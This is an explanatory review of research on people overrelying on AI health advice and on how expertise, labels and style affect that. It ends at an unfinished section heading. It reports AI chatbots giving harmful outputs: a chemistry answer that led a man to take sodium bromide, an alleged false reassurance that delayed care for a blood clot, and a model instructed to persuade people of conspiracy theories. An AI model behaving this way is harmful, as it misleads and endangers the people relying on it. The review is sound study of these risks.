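# Overreliance on AI health advice and the role of users' expertise

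## Health questions put to chatbots, and what overreliance means

Overreliance on AI health advice means following advice from an AI system when that advice is wrong. The systems are mostly chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on large language models (LLMs), programs that generate text in response to text. Patients ask them about symptoms, drugs and test results, and some doctors consult them about patients. Researchers in medicine, psychology and human-computer interaction study how well people tell good answers from bad ones, and whether medical or technical knowledge helps.

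*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department and said his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital put him on an involuntary psychiatric hold. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which doctors often saw in the early twentieth century, when many over-the-counter medicines contained bromide salts. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre; the normal range ends at 7.3. Once he improved, he explained that he had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, but could find only advice about cutting down on sodium. He had studied nutrition in college and decided to experiment on himself by cutting out chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium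 bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. He recovered after three weeks in hospital.

Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the patient's conversation with the chatbot and could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. The man may well have read a correct statement about chemistry, one that is true of cleaning products, and applied it to his diet. It is therefore hard to say whether the advice was wrong or he misapplied it. His schooling in nutrition did not protect him and seems to have given him the idea. A single case cannot show how often this happens.

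Reassurance can also do harm. In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit* (2026) summarises the complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT described his dizziness and swings in blood pressure as "not something dangerous" and advised him to stay in his recliner. Winters says he put off treatment for about six weeks, until a massive pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lungs) nearly killed him. If these allegations are true, his overreliance consisted of staying at home, which leaves far less trace in medical records than swallowing poison does.

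### How many people ask

In a poll by KFF, a US health policy research organisation, 32% of American adults said they had put health questions to AI in the past year (*1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information*, 2026). In May, 29% of the 2,480 adults KFF (2026) surveyed said they sought health information from AI tools at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The wording of the question matters in such polls. In an October 2025 Pew Research Center survey, reported by PBS, about two in ten adults said they get health information from chatbots "at least sometimes", compared with about 85% for health care providers.

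According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), more than 5% of ChatGPT messages worldwide concern healthcare, one in four of its more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare each week, and more than 40 million people do so daily. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in July that more than 300 million people ask health-related questions each week, up from the 230 million that its *Introducing ChatGPT Health* reported in January.

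The widely cited figure of 40 million a day counts everyone who asks ordinary ChatGPT about healthcare, but some sources misreport it. Mount Sinai's press release *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* attributes it to ChatGPT Health, the separate product that lets people connect their medical records. That cannot be right, because Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) appeared on 5 January and OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January. The headline of Becker's Hospital Review's *40 million Americans use ChatGPT for healthcare* is also wrong, because the 40 million are not all Americans. A different figure of 40 million, in circulation since November, comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* and counts the messages Americans send each week about somebody else's healthcare.

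The mix-up matters when reading safety research. Until 23 July 2026, only a limited group had access to ChatGPT Health, and OpenAI found that even within that group, more than 70% of health conversations took place outside the product. A test of ChatGPT Health from the first half of the year therefore examined a product that most people with health questions were not using.

Doctors also use these systems, though the figures are older and less precise. OpenAI cites an American Medical Association survey in which 66% of US physicians had used AI for at least one purpose in 2024, up from 38% the year before. Most of those purposes had little to do with judging a case, and only 12% of physicians had used AI to help with a diagnosis.

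### Trust, reliance and the ways reliance goes wrong

Trust is a user's belief that a chatbot is dependable, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire. Reliance is what the user does with the chatbot's advice, such as adopting it, adopting part of it, or rejecting it. The two tend to go together, but either can occur alone. Someone who trusts a chatbot may still drive to the hospital against its advice because a parent died with the same symptoms. Someone else may doubt the chatbot but follow its advice because they have no doctor. The second situation is probably common. KFF reports that among Americans who used AI for health information, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% gave the lack of a regular provider.

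Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting or ignoring right advice. Neither depends on how often someone uses a chatbot, although in everyday speech "overreliance" often means using a thing too much. A woman who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day and follows every answer has not overrelied if all the answers are right. The man with the sodium bromide may have overrelied on the basis of only one conversation.

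| | The user follows the advice | The user rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| The advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| The advice is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Trust is calibrated when it rises and falls with the actual quality of the advice. Discernment, the corresponding measure of behavior, is the difference between how often a user accepts right advice and how often the same user accepts wrong advice. A user can have a realistic view of an adviser and still have no discernment. Suppose a man knows that a chatbot gets eight in ten health questions right. If he cannot tell which two answers are wrong, he will accept them as readily as the right ones, and knowing the average will not help him much when he has one urgent question.

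Deference is following the AI whether it is right or wrong. A fully deferential user has zero discernment by definition, but how much that user overrelies depends entirely on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI were never wrong, the user would not overrely at all.

Automation bias is a tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgment. Many writers use the term interchangeably with overreliance, as Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) do in their review of the field in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. The distinction is useful for questions about expertise. A layperson who has no idea what a rash is and accepts a wrong answer about it has overrelied, but this does not show automation bias, because they had no judgment of their own to set aside and might have believed a leaflet just as readily. A dermatologist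 who recognises the rash but changes their mind after reading a different diagnosis on the screen is much more likely to be showing automation bias. To demonstrate the bias, a researcher has to know what the person would have decided without the machine, either from an earlier answer or from a comparison group that worked alone.

### Kinds of expertise

"Expert" can refer to several attributes, and one person may not have all of them. Domain expertise is knowledge and practice in the subject of the advice, here medicine. Task expertise is the narrower skill of doing a specific job, such as reading X-rays. A psychiatrist has plenty of domain expertise but may still be poor at spotting a hairline fracture on an X-ray. If an experiment finds that "doctors" followed wrong advice about X-rays, the interpretation of that result depends a good deal on how skilled those doctors were at reading them.

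AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and how they fail. A software engineer may know that a language model can produce fluent but false statements, yet have no idea what dose of a painkiller damages the liver. The engineer has reason to be wary of every answer but cannot tell which ones are false. A pharmacist may spot a wrong dose immediately but not know that a language model can invent a reference.

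People can also believe strongly in their own expertise when they have little of it. In KFF's May poll, 56% of adults were at least somewhat confident that they could tell true health information from false when it came from AI chatbots. Confidence was more common among people who used AI for health at least monthly (69%) than among those who used it occasionally or never (51%), and more common among college graduates than among people with less education. KFF asked people to rate this ability but did not test it, so the poll doesn't show whether the confident respondents were right about themselves. It also doesn't show that confidence has risen since 2024, when KFF reported that 56% were not confident, because the earlier question was about information from chatbots in general rather than health information.

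Careful studies measure these attributes separately. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment on risk warnings in chatbots' health answers, measured participants' AI literacy, their self-reported familiarity with AI, how often they already used it and how comfortable they felt asking it about health. A single score for "experience with AI" would have been much the same for a frequent user who knows nothing about how the systems fail and an engineer who rarely uses them.

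### How researchers measure reliance

The most informative figures are the rates at which users accept correct advice and wrong advice. Discernment is the first rate minus the second. A user who accepts 90% of correct advice and 85% of wrong advice has a discernment of 5 percentage points and accepts almost everything. A user who accepts 70% of correct advice and 30% of wrong advice has a discernment of 40 points, but rejects 30% of correct advice. An overall acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish a discerning user from one who rejects answers at random.

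Researchers define reliance differently, so figures for "reliance" in two papers may measure different things. According to Ashktorab and colleagues, some define it as the accuracy of people's decisions when the advice is right or wrong, some as the ratio of wrong advice followed to wrong advice not followed, and some as a ratio that also includes right advice. They also describe a two-part measure by Schemmer and colleagues, called appropriateness of reliance, which scores separately how well people rely on the AI and how well they rely on themselves.

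All acceptance rates can include people who would have done the same thing without the advice. A woman who reads that her chest pain needs an ambulance and then calls one may have been about to call anyway. To account for this, researchers ask participants for an answer before and after they see the advice, and measure how often those who first disagreed with it switch. Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) used this design in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, with 385 people in the United Kingdom. Each read one of 27 descriptions of real patients' symptoms and chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment within days, and waiting at home. Deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where, is called triage. They then read advice generated by an OpenAI model and chose again. Only 146 of the 385 had disagreed with the AI at first,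 so only those 146 could switch to its advice.

Measuring how often people switch to the AI's answer has drawbacks too. Switching shows reliance, but it is a good thing when the AI is right, so researchers still have to sort the switches by the quality of the advice to identify overreliance. The procedure may also alter what it measures. Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a known way to reduce overreliance, one of several techniques that Ashktorab and colleagues describe as cognitive forcing functions. At home, people mostly ask the chatbot before they have settled on an answer, so experiments that require a first answer could understate how much people are swayed in ordinary use.

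Overreliance is even harder to count with chatbots, because they can give a paragraph of advice rather than a yes or no. Ashktorab and colleagues had 34 people write customer-service replies with help from a language model that sometimes supplied false statements. Participants often added the model's text to an answer they had already got right, even where the two conflicted, so they neither simply accepted nor rejected the advice. Similarly, a patient might keep taking a prescribed drug and add a supplement that a chatbot proposed, and the combination can be worse than either choice alone.

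The last measure compares confidence with accuracy. If a person reports being 80% sure of each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be right. Fewer means the person is overconfident, and more means they are underconfident. Unlike acceptance rates, this comparison can show when a chatbot's advice makes someone much surer of their answers without improving them. A patient who is sure is presumably less likely to seek a second opinion.

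### Why trust questionnaires can diverge from behaviour

Much of the literature relies on questionnaires, because it is far easier to ask people whether they trust an AI than to watch what they do with its advice. The questions vary widely. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* (2022), an experiment with symptom-checker apps, combined items on faith in the system and willingness to act with items on satisfaction and comprehension. The general-trust scale in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* covers "AI assistants like ChatGPT or similar tools" as a class, with statements such as "I can always rely on them in a tough health situation." *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) had participants rate thirteen statements after each set of health information, including one that the information appeared objective, and also took behavioural and physiological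 measurements. A high questionnaire score may therefore mean that a person likes a kind of product, finds a text objective or expects to act on it, but it does not show whether the person follows the advice.

Kopka and colleagues built the TAIGHA scale to measure trust closer to the point where a user decides whether to follow advice. They argue that most existing questionnaires measure trustworthiness, a property of the system, when they should measure trust, an attitude of the user. The scale's ten statements concern one piece of advice that the person has just read. Five measure trust ("I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice") and five measure distrust, which they treat as a separate but closely related factor, not simply as low trust. A short version has four statements. Internal consistency, or how closely answers to related statements agree, is very high, at 0.94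 out of a maximum of 1 for trust.

Trust was much more weakly linked to behaviour. Among the 146 people who had disagreed with the AI, the trust score correlated at 0.35 with switching to its advice, which means that about 12% of the variation in switching (0.35 squared) goes along with variation in trust. Distrust correlated at −0.19. The Trust in Automated Systems Survey, the older and most widely used general questionnaire, correlated at 0.24, and a questionnaire on people's general propensity to trust technology correlated at 0.07, which is close to zero. Questions about the specific advice therefore seem to predict switching better, although with so few people the margins of error for 0.35 and 0.24 overlap widely.

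The 0.35 could understate or overstate the link between trust and conduct. A graded score can never match a yes-or-no outcome perfectly, which lowers the figure. But participants filled in the questionnaire after making their second choice, and people who have just taken advice may persuade themselves that it was good, which would raise the figure. Some gap between trust and conduct should be expected in any case, because a mild preference and a firm conviction can both lead someone to go to the emergency department. The user's own first opinion, money, distance and fear also affect the decision.

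Even a perfect questionnaire can show whether trust is calibrated only if the advice varies in quality. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) included such variation when it tested a widely used general trust questionnaire with AI systems. The researchers showed people a trustworthy and an untrustworthy AI and predicted higher trust scores for the trustworthy one. A study that gives everyone the same good advice and finds high trust cannot show whether participants would have trusted bad advice as much. Kopka and colleagues' coding of switches has the same limit, since it records whether people moved towards the AI but not whether they were right to.

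### Why accuracy alone does not show calibration

How often people using an AI end up with the correct answer matters most to patients, but without trust and acceptance rates, that number can completely hide how people reached their answers. In an invented example, user A accepts all advice. User B accepts 90% of right advice and ends up wrong whenever B rejects right advice. When the advice is wrong, B still ends up with the correct answer in 40% of cases. If the AI is right on a share *p* of questions, A's share of correct answers is *p* and B's is 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*).

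| AI right, out of 100 | A's score | B's score | Right answers B throws away | Wrong advice B corrects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 70 | 6 | 16 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | 8 |
| 95 | 95 | 87.5 | 9.5 | 2 |

When the AI is right 80 times in 100, A and B get the same score, but A has no discernment and B has a fair amount. If the questions are yes-or-no, B accepts 90% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice, a difference of 30 points. A researcher who saw only the scores would miss this. Their mistakes also differ. All 20 of A's come from following wrong advice, while B makes 12 that way and 8 by rejecting right advice. Whether that is an improvement depends on the conditions involved. Rejecting sound advice to rest a sprained ankle does little harm, but believing false reassurance about a blood clot can be fatal.

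If both users had a worse AI, right 60 times in 100, B's scepticism would produce ten extra correct answers. With a better one, right 95 times in 100, the same scepticism would lose 7.5, because B would have little wrong advice to catch and much more right advice to reject. Blind deference does serious harm when the adviser is poor, but it does little harm and can even help when the adviser is very good. Judging deferential patients therefore requires knowing how often health chatbots actually err.

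The mix of advice in an experiment has the same effect. Researchers often make the AI wrong far more frequently than it would be in practice, since otherwise they would need thousands of questions to observe enough errors. Such a study makes B look prudent and A reckless, but the ranking may flip with the mix of advice people get at home. The two acceptance rates are safer to apply outside the laboratory than a total score is. They could still change, because a better AI's remaining errors may be harder to notice and people who see fewer errors may stop looking for them.

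The arithmetic also makes precise how expertise might protect users. B does as well as A when the odds of the AI being right equal B's rate of correcting wrong advice divided by B's rate of rejecting right advice. Those rates are 0.4 and 0.1, so the break-even odds are four to one, meaning the AI is right 80% of the time. A specialist who corrected 70% of wrong advice and rejected only 2% of right advice would have break-even odds of 35 to one. The specialist's judgment would therefore add correct answers until the AI was right about 97% of the time. A doctor who was only more suspicious, and rejected right and wrong advice alike, would not get this benefit.

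## Whether laypeople can tell accurate AI answers from inaccurate ones

Judging how much medical expertise protects people requires knowing how well they do without it, and studies of laypeople have found different results. In a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), participants rated doubtful answers from a language model about as highly as answers from doctors. In a more recent European survey, participants trusted wrong advice far less than right advice. The two studies used very different kinds of wrong answer, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

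### The MIT experiments

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer health questions from the public, and had GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, also answer them. Four physicians from Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, then judged whether all the information in each GPT-3 answer was accurate, choosing between "yes", "maybe" and "no". An answer counted as high-accuracy if none of its ratings were "no" and at most two were "maybe", and as low-accuracy if its ratings were mostly "maybe" or worse. Of GPT-3's answers, 56% were high-accuracy and 44% low-accuracy.

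The researchers compiled 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy AI answers from this material. They ran three online experiments with about 100 people each, and every participant read ten questions, each with one answer.

In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They guessed right 50% of the time for doctors' answers, 53% for high-accuracy AI answers and 50% for low-accuracy ones, which is about what chance would produce. They still rated their confidence in these guesses at nearly 4 out of 5, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. These guesses don't show whether participants could judge accuracy, because a reader who can't tell who wrote an answer may still notice that it is wrong.

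The second experiment bears more directly on accuracy. Its 96 participants did not know where the answers came from. They judged whether each answer was valid, yes or no, and rated it from 1 to 5 on several other questions.

| | High-accuracy AI | Low-accuracy AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthy | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Complete and satisfactory | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
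| Would follow the advice | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |
| Would seek medical attention | 3.56 | 3.66 | 3.42 |

High-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' answers on the first three measures. Low-accuracy AI answers scored slightly higher on all three, but those differences could be due to chance. The three kinds of answer did not differ significantly on willingness to follow the advice or on seeking medical attention.

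Shekar and colleagues conclude that people trust AI answers as much as doctors' answers, regardless of the AI answers' accuracy. The comparison with doctors supports part of this, since participants accepted 87% of the low-accuracy AI answers as valid. But it does not show whether readers distinguished good AI answers from bad ones, which requires comparing the AI answers with each other. Participants accepted 95% of the high-accuracy answers as valid, 8 percentage points more than for the low-accuracy ones. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would still turn up about 12% of the time (p = 0.12). That figure includes a correction for making three comparisons at once, and would be about 6% without it. For trustworthiness, the corresponding figure is 16%. Researchers usually require less than 5% to call a difference significant, so the experiment does not establish whether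 readers could tell the two apart.

The third experiment mainly tested source labels, but it also measured the same gap in a new group of 100 people, who read answers from the same pool. Depending on the label, they judged 95% to 96% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid and 86% to 90% of the low-accuracy ones. Because different people produced nearly the same gap, it is probably real for these particular answers, though small. If calling an answer valid counts as accepting it, these readers had a discernment of roughly 8 points. "Overtrust" seems a fair word for that, as long as the low-accuracy answers really were bad.

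### How bad the low-accuracy answers were

Some answers in the low-accuracy group may not have been inaccurate. The physicians' instructions defined "maybe" as information that is "up for debate or is very dependent on the situation". An answer that got one "yes" and three "maybes" went into the low-accuracy group even though no physician had found an error in it. A layperson who called such an answer valid was not obviously mistaken.

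One of the published examples shows how little basis a layperson may have for judging an answer. A patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor on HealthTap said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drain that treats it. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". Someone who knows nothing about lungs will find nothing to object to in that reply, because it makes almost no definite claim.

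The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers they were grading. To find out whether this affected their ratings, the researchers asked six other physicians to rate the AI's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source. They also asked three of the original four physicians to rate the doctors' answers. Each score is the sum of three physicians' ratings and ranges from 3 to 9.

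| Average accuracy score | Doctors' answers | AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians did not know the source | 8.24 | 8.11 |
| Physicians knew the source | 8.12 | 7.00 |

Physicians who saw the answers without labels rated GPT-3 about as accurate as the doctors, but a separate group who saw labels marked it down by more than a point. The second group can't simply have been stricter, because both groups scored the doctors' answers almost identically.

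The physicians who knew the source may have been prejudiced against AI, in which case some "low-accuracy" answers were good and the laypeople were right to accept them. Or knowing the source may have led these physicians to read more carefully and catch errors that the other physicians missed. The scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Either possibility makes it harder to say how much bad advice the laypeople accepted, because the low-accuracy label came from these physicians.

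A few of the study's stronger claims go beyond these data. Shekar and colleagues write that participants were inclined to follow "potentially harmful" advice, but the physicians graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and how definite they were, not for harm. The researchers also report that experts found AI answers more thorough and accurate than doctors' answers, and a later MIT Media Lab abstract, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, repeats this claim. But the physicians rated the AI answers slightly lower on both accuracy and completeness, even when the answers were unlabeled.

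The experiments also can't show whether doctors rely on AI more wisely than laypeople do, because the physicians in them served as graders and received no advice that they could follow or reject.

GPT-3 is long superseded, and current models make far fewer mistakes, though they still make some. HealthDay's *Chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026) describes a February 2025 audit in which Tiller and colleagues asked five popular chatbots about subjects such as cancer, vaccines and nutrition. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. The auditors chose subjects that attract misinformation, so the share of problematic answers to everyday questions was probably lower, and newer versions have since replaced those chatbots too. Shekar and colleagues expect their findings about readers to hold for later models.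 That is plausible, but they tested only one model, and people's reactions to GPT-3's vague answers don't show how they would react to a better model's rarer and more specific errors.

### Errors that laypeople do notice

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) surveyed 115 people in August 2025, most of them in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Participants read 15 short exchanges with a chatbot about five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn, and a child with a high fever. For each problem, the researchers had an AI tool write two accurate replies and one inaccurate one. Inaccuracy lowered trust by about 2 points on a 7-point scale, far more than anything else the researchers measured.

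Across all replies, participants agreed that the advice was accurate 75% of the time when it was and 23% of the time when it was not. The difference is a little over 50 points, compared with 8 in the MIT experiment. Even the most convincing inaccurate reply persuaded fewer people (36%) than the least convincing accurate one (62%). Participants rated their willingness to follow the advice at an average of about 5.1 out of 7 for accurate replies and 3.1 for inaccurate ones.

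The difference in answer options explains little of the contrast between the European survey and the MIT study. Shekar and colleagues at MIT asked for a yes or a no, while Denecke and Gabarron also offered a neutral option. Even if every neutral answer had been a yes, the gap in the European survey would still be about 44 points.

The kind of error matters more. GPT-3's low-accuracy answers were its ordinary attempts at patients' questions, some of them obscure, whereas Denecke and Gabarron asked for inaccurate advice about familiar symptoms and got some crude examples. One reply told a user with worsening heartburn to ignore it because "Heartburn is never dangerous", and 11% of participants thought the reply accurate. More participants accepted a milder error, with 36% agreeing that a headache with disturbed vision was "probably just eye strain or dehydration". The researchers also judged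 the replies' accuracy themselves, without a clinician's check, and errors that they could spot without a doctor's help are likely to stand out to many participants too.

The order of the replies also helped participants. Everyone read them in the same sequence, with the inaccurate reply for each of the five problems between the two accurate ones. For chest pain, participants first read a reply that warned of a possible heart attack and told the user to call the emergency services, and then read the inaccurate one. They could also go back and change earlier answers. A person at home who gets a wrong reply usually has no correct one to compare it with. The survey therefore probably makes laypeople look more discerning than they are in practice, and because it included only five wrong replies, its 50-point gap is weak evidence about medical errors in general.

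Denecke and Gabarron also asked participants how confident they were in understanding health information. More confident participants did not trust the chatbot significantly more or less than others did. This result doesn't show whether they were better at spotting errors, because the statistical model estimated each person's average trust across accurate and inaccurate replies.

### Common sense as a test of advice

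Both results make sense if laypeople mostly check advice against what they already believe. Almost everyone has heard that chest pain can mean a heart attack, but very few people know what causes air under the skin.

An American experiment supports this explanation and shows the downside of relying on common sense. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) had 1,502 adults read conversations in which a fictional patient asked for advice, one about lowering cholesterol and another about chest discomfort. Some participants read intuitive advice, such as eating less saturated fat or going straight to the emergency room. Others read advice that the researchers considered accurate but counterintuitive. For cholesterol, it allowed full-fat dairy along with fewer carbohydrates, and for chest discomfort, it recommended treating acid reflux because the patient's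 circumstances made a heart attack unlikely.

Participants rated the intuitive advice as more credible, at 3.46 against 3.12 on a 5-point scale. The gap was 0.20 points for cholesterol and 0.48 for chest discomfort. They were also more willing to say that the patient should take the intuitive advice. So the instinct that helps people reject false reassurance about chest pain can also make them reject sound reassurance. This bias may be sensible for anyone who can't assess the risk, since an unnecessary trip to hospital does less harm than an untreated heart attack, but it is still underreliance. How discerning laypeople appear therefore depends heavily on whether common belief about the question is right. When it is wrong, they may reject good advice and accept bad.

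### Fluent and conversational answers

People who lack the knowledge to check an answer can still judge it by its style. In the second MIT experiment, participants rated their understanding at 4.58 out of 5 for high-accuracy AI answers, 4.48 for low-accuracy AI answers and 3.97 for doctors' answers. The researchers found no significant difference between the AI and doctors' answers in length or in reading difficulty, which they measured with a standard readability formula. But that formula uses only the length of words and sentences, so it does not account for spelling mistakes or muddled grammar, and the doctors' answers, taken from HealthTap, read as if written in a hurry. One reply about taping an athlete's fingers misspells "circulation" and runs several instructions together. GPT-3 wrote clean sentences whether or not it had the facts right. This could well be why participants preferred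 its answers, although Shekar and colleagues did not test this by varying the quality of the prose.

A confident tone may not make wrong answers more convincing. Denecke and Gabarron showed participants chatbot replies, some worded confidently and others tentatively. Participants accepted the two tentative wrong replies more often (31% of the time) than the three confident wrong ones (17%). These replies concerned different problems, so tone may not explain the difference, although a tentative claim is harder to refute than an absolute one. Participants also rated how confident the chatbot sounded. Every accurate reply scored between 4.8 and 5.8 out of 7, and every inaccurate one between 3.9 and 4.3, whatever its intended tone. People seem to perceive advice as confident when they already find it convincing. If so, a link between perceived confidence and trust wouldn't prove that a confident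 tone increases trust.

*Chat but Verify*, by Liao and Sundar, isolated the effect of an AI health assistant's style by keeping the content fixed and changing only how it was presented. The 477 adults in the study believed they were helping to test a new assistant, but it followed a script that included false claims. One was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to a Penn State news release by McVerry (2026), *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The conversational version greeted users, made small talk, remembered details from earlier in the chat and displayed its text letter by letter, as if typing. The other version lacked these features, according to a Russian news report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), which describes both versions.

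Participants trusted the conversational version of the assistant more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. Small talk weakened that assumption, and trust rose as it weakened. Век reports that the conversational style did not lead participants to think the assistant was more accurate or objective.

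The researchers also tested ways of checking the claims. One group had no way to check, a second saw a cue they could not act on, a third had to click a button that checked the information, and a fourth could choose whether to click. The cue alone did not lower trust. People who checked found the information less credible, but only 61 of the 122 people who had a choice decided to check. Those 61 may have been more doubtful to begin with, so the group that had to check gives better evidence that checking lowers credibility.

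Because all the participants received false claims, this experiment can't measure how well people tell true claims from false ones. Greetings and small talk might raise trust in true claims just as much, which would make people more deferential but no worse at telling the two apart. The outcomes were also ratings, which are weak evidence of whether a patient would give up chemotherapy for ginger.

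Research outside medicine suggests that language models can argue for false beliefs about as well as for true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it. It moved people's beliefs substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth, and people who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the model as more informative than those who heard the case against it. However, arguing against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and an instruction to provide only accurate information made the model much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Health chatbots are seldom designed to mislead people, so the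 experiment is weak evidence of how often users end up with false medical beliefs. But it does suggest that people who start out unsure will not reliably notice when a well-argued case is false.

### What happens when people know that an AI is answering

The MIT participants' enthusiasm for AI answers came mostly from people who did not know an AI had written them. People think less of the answers when they know the source. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed people four short medical exchanges, on giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. Everyone read the same text, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had corrected. The researchers told some participants that a physician had written it, others that an AI had, and others that the two had worked together.

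In the first study, with 1,050 people, those who believed that a physician alone had written the advice found it more reliable and more empathetic than the other two groups did, but not easier to understand. The pattern was the same in a second study of 1,230 people, who were representative of the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. People in that study were also less willing to follow the advice if they thought an AI had been involved. These effects are small. For reliability in the first study, the difference was 0.28 standard deviations. This means that a random reader from the physician group would give a higher rating than a random reader from the AI group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

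The second study excluded the roughly 9% of participants who could not recall the supposed source at the end. This is reasonable for testing how a label affects people who notice it, but real users sometimes overlook labels, so the average effect outside the laboratory may be smaller. When Reis and colleagues offered participants a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers, 18.5% of the AI group saved it, compared with 19.3% of the physician group. People may therefore rate AI advice slightly lower in a survey and still want to use the tool.

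In their experiment, Landrum and colleagues attributed the advice to a registered nurse, an "AI nurse" with special medical training, or ChatGPT. On a 5-point credibility scale, advice from the human nurse scored 3.53, from the AI nurse 3.13 and from ChatGPT 3.21. Describing the AI nurse as medically trained gave it no advantage. The source label affected credibility about as much as whether the advice was intuitive. It had less effect on whether participants thought the patient should take the advice, with the nurse scoring 3.36 out of 4 and the two AI sources 3.20 and 3.22. Participants rated all three sources as fairly competent, so they gave AI advice less weight but did not dismiss it.

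People prefer AI answers when they don't know the source, but rate them lower when they know the source is AI. These findings are compatible because a reader can like the text and distrust its author. In the unlabelled MIT experiment, participants compared GPT-3's tidy paragraphs with doctors' hasty ones. In the label experiments, the wording stayed the same and only the author's name changed.

The third MIT experiment shows how the two tendencies combine, because it varied both the text and the label. The researchers told each participant that all the answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with an AI's help. Each answer's label was true for about a third of the participants.

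| Answers with a true label | Judged valid | Trustworthy (1 to 5) | Would follow (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' answers | 86% | 4.15 | 3.85 |
| High-accuracy AI answers | 95% | 4.10 | 3.93 |
| Low-accuracy AI answers | 88% | 3.93 | 3.69 |

When the answers carried true labels, participants no longer rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more trustworthy than the doctors' answers, but they still rated them as more valid. Distrust of the AI label roughly offset liking for the AI's prose. The groups were small, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little. Adding a doctor's name alongside the AI's did not help much. Participants rated high-accuracy AI answers at 4.10 for trustworthiness whether they thought an AI had written them alone or had assisted a doctor. Reis and colleagues likewise found that a physician's involvement did not remove the penalty for the AI label.

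For patients, it matters whether an AI label makes people more discerning or just more suspicious. The experiments by Reis and colleagues and by Landrum and colleagues used accurate advice, so any trust the label removed was trust in good advice. The MIT data allow a rough comparison between accurate and inaccurate answers. Participants rated their trust in high-accuracy AI answers at 4.55 when they believed a doctor had written them and at 4.10 when they believed an AI had, a drop of 0.45. For low-accuracy answers, trust fell from 4.09 to 3.93, a drop of 0.16 that could easily be chance. If anything, then, the AI label reduced trust in good answers more than in bad ones. It did not noticeably change whether participants said they would follow either kind.

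The label doesn't affect everyone equally. Landrum and colleagues measured medical scepticism with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do". People who agreed more strongly tended to rate the AI nurse as more competent, but the correlation was weak (0.18, or about 3% of the variation in ratings). The researchers suggest that AI may appeal to people who distrust medical institutions because it seems impartial and leaves them in charge. If so, ChatGPT's ratings should also have risen with scepticism, but they did not. The survey also did not test whether people who score high on this scale have the medical judgement they believe they have.

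## What laypeople decide after talking to a chatbot

In most of the rating studies, people read answers that researchers had already obtained, but someone using a chatbot at home has to describe the problem, decide what to ask and choose which suggestions to act on. When researchers at the University of Oxford tested this process, people with a chatbot did no better than people without one, although the same chatbots almost always named a relevant condition when they received the full case.

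### The Oxford trial

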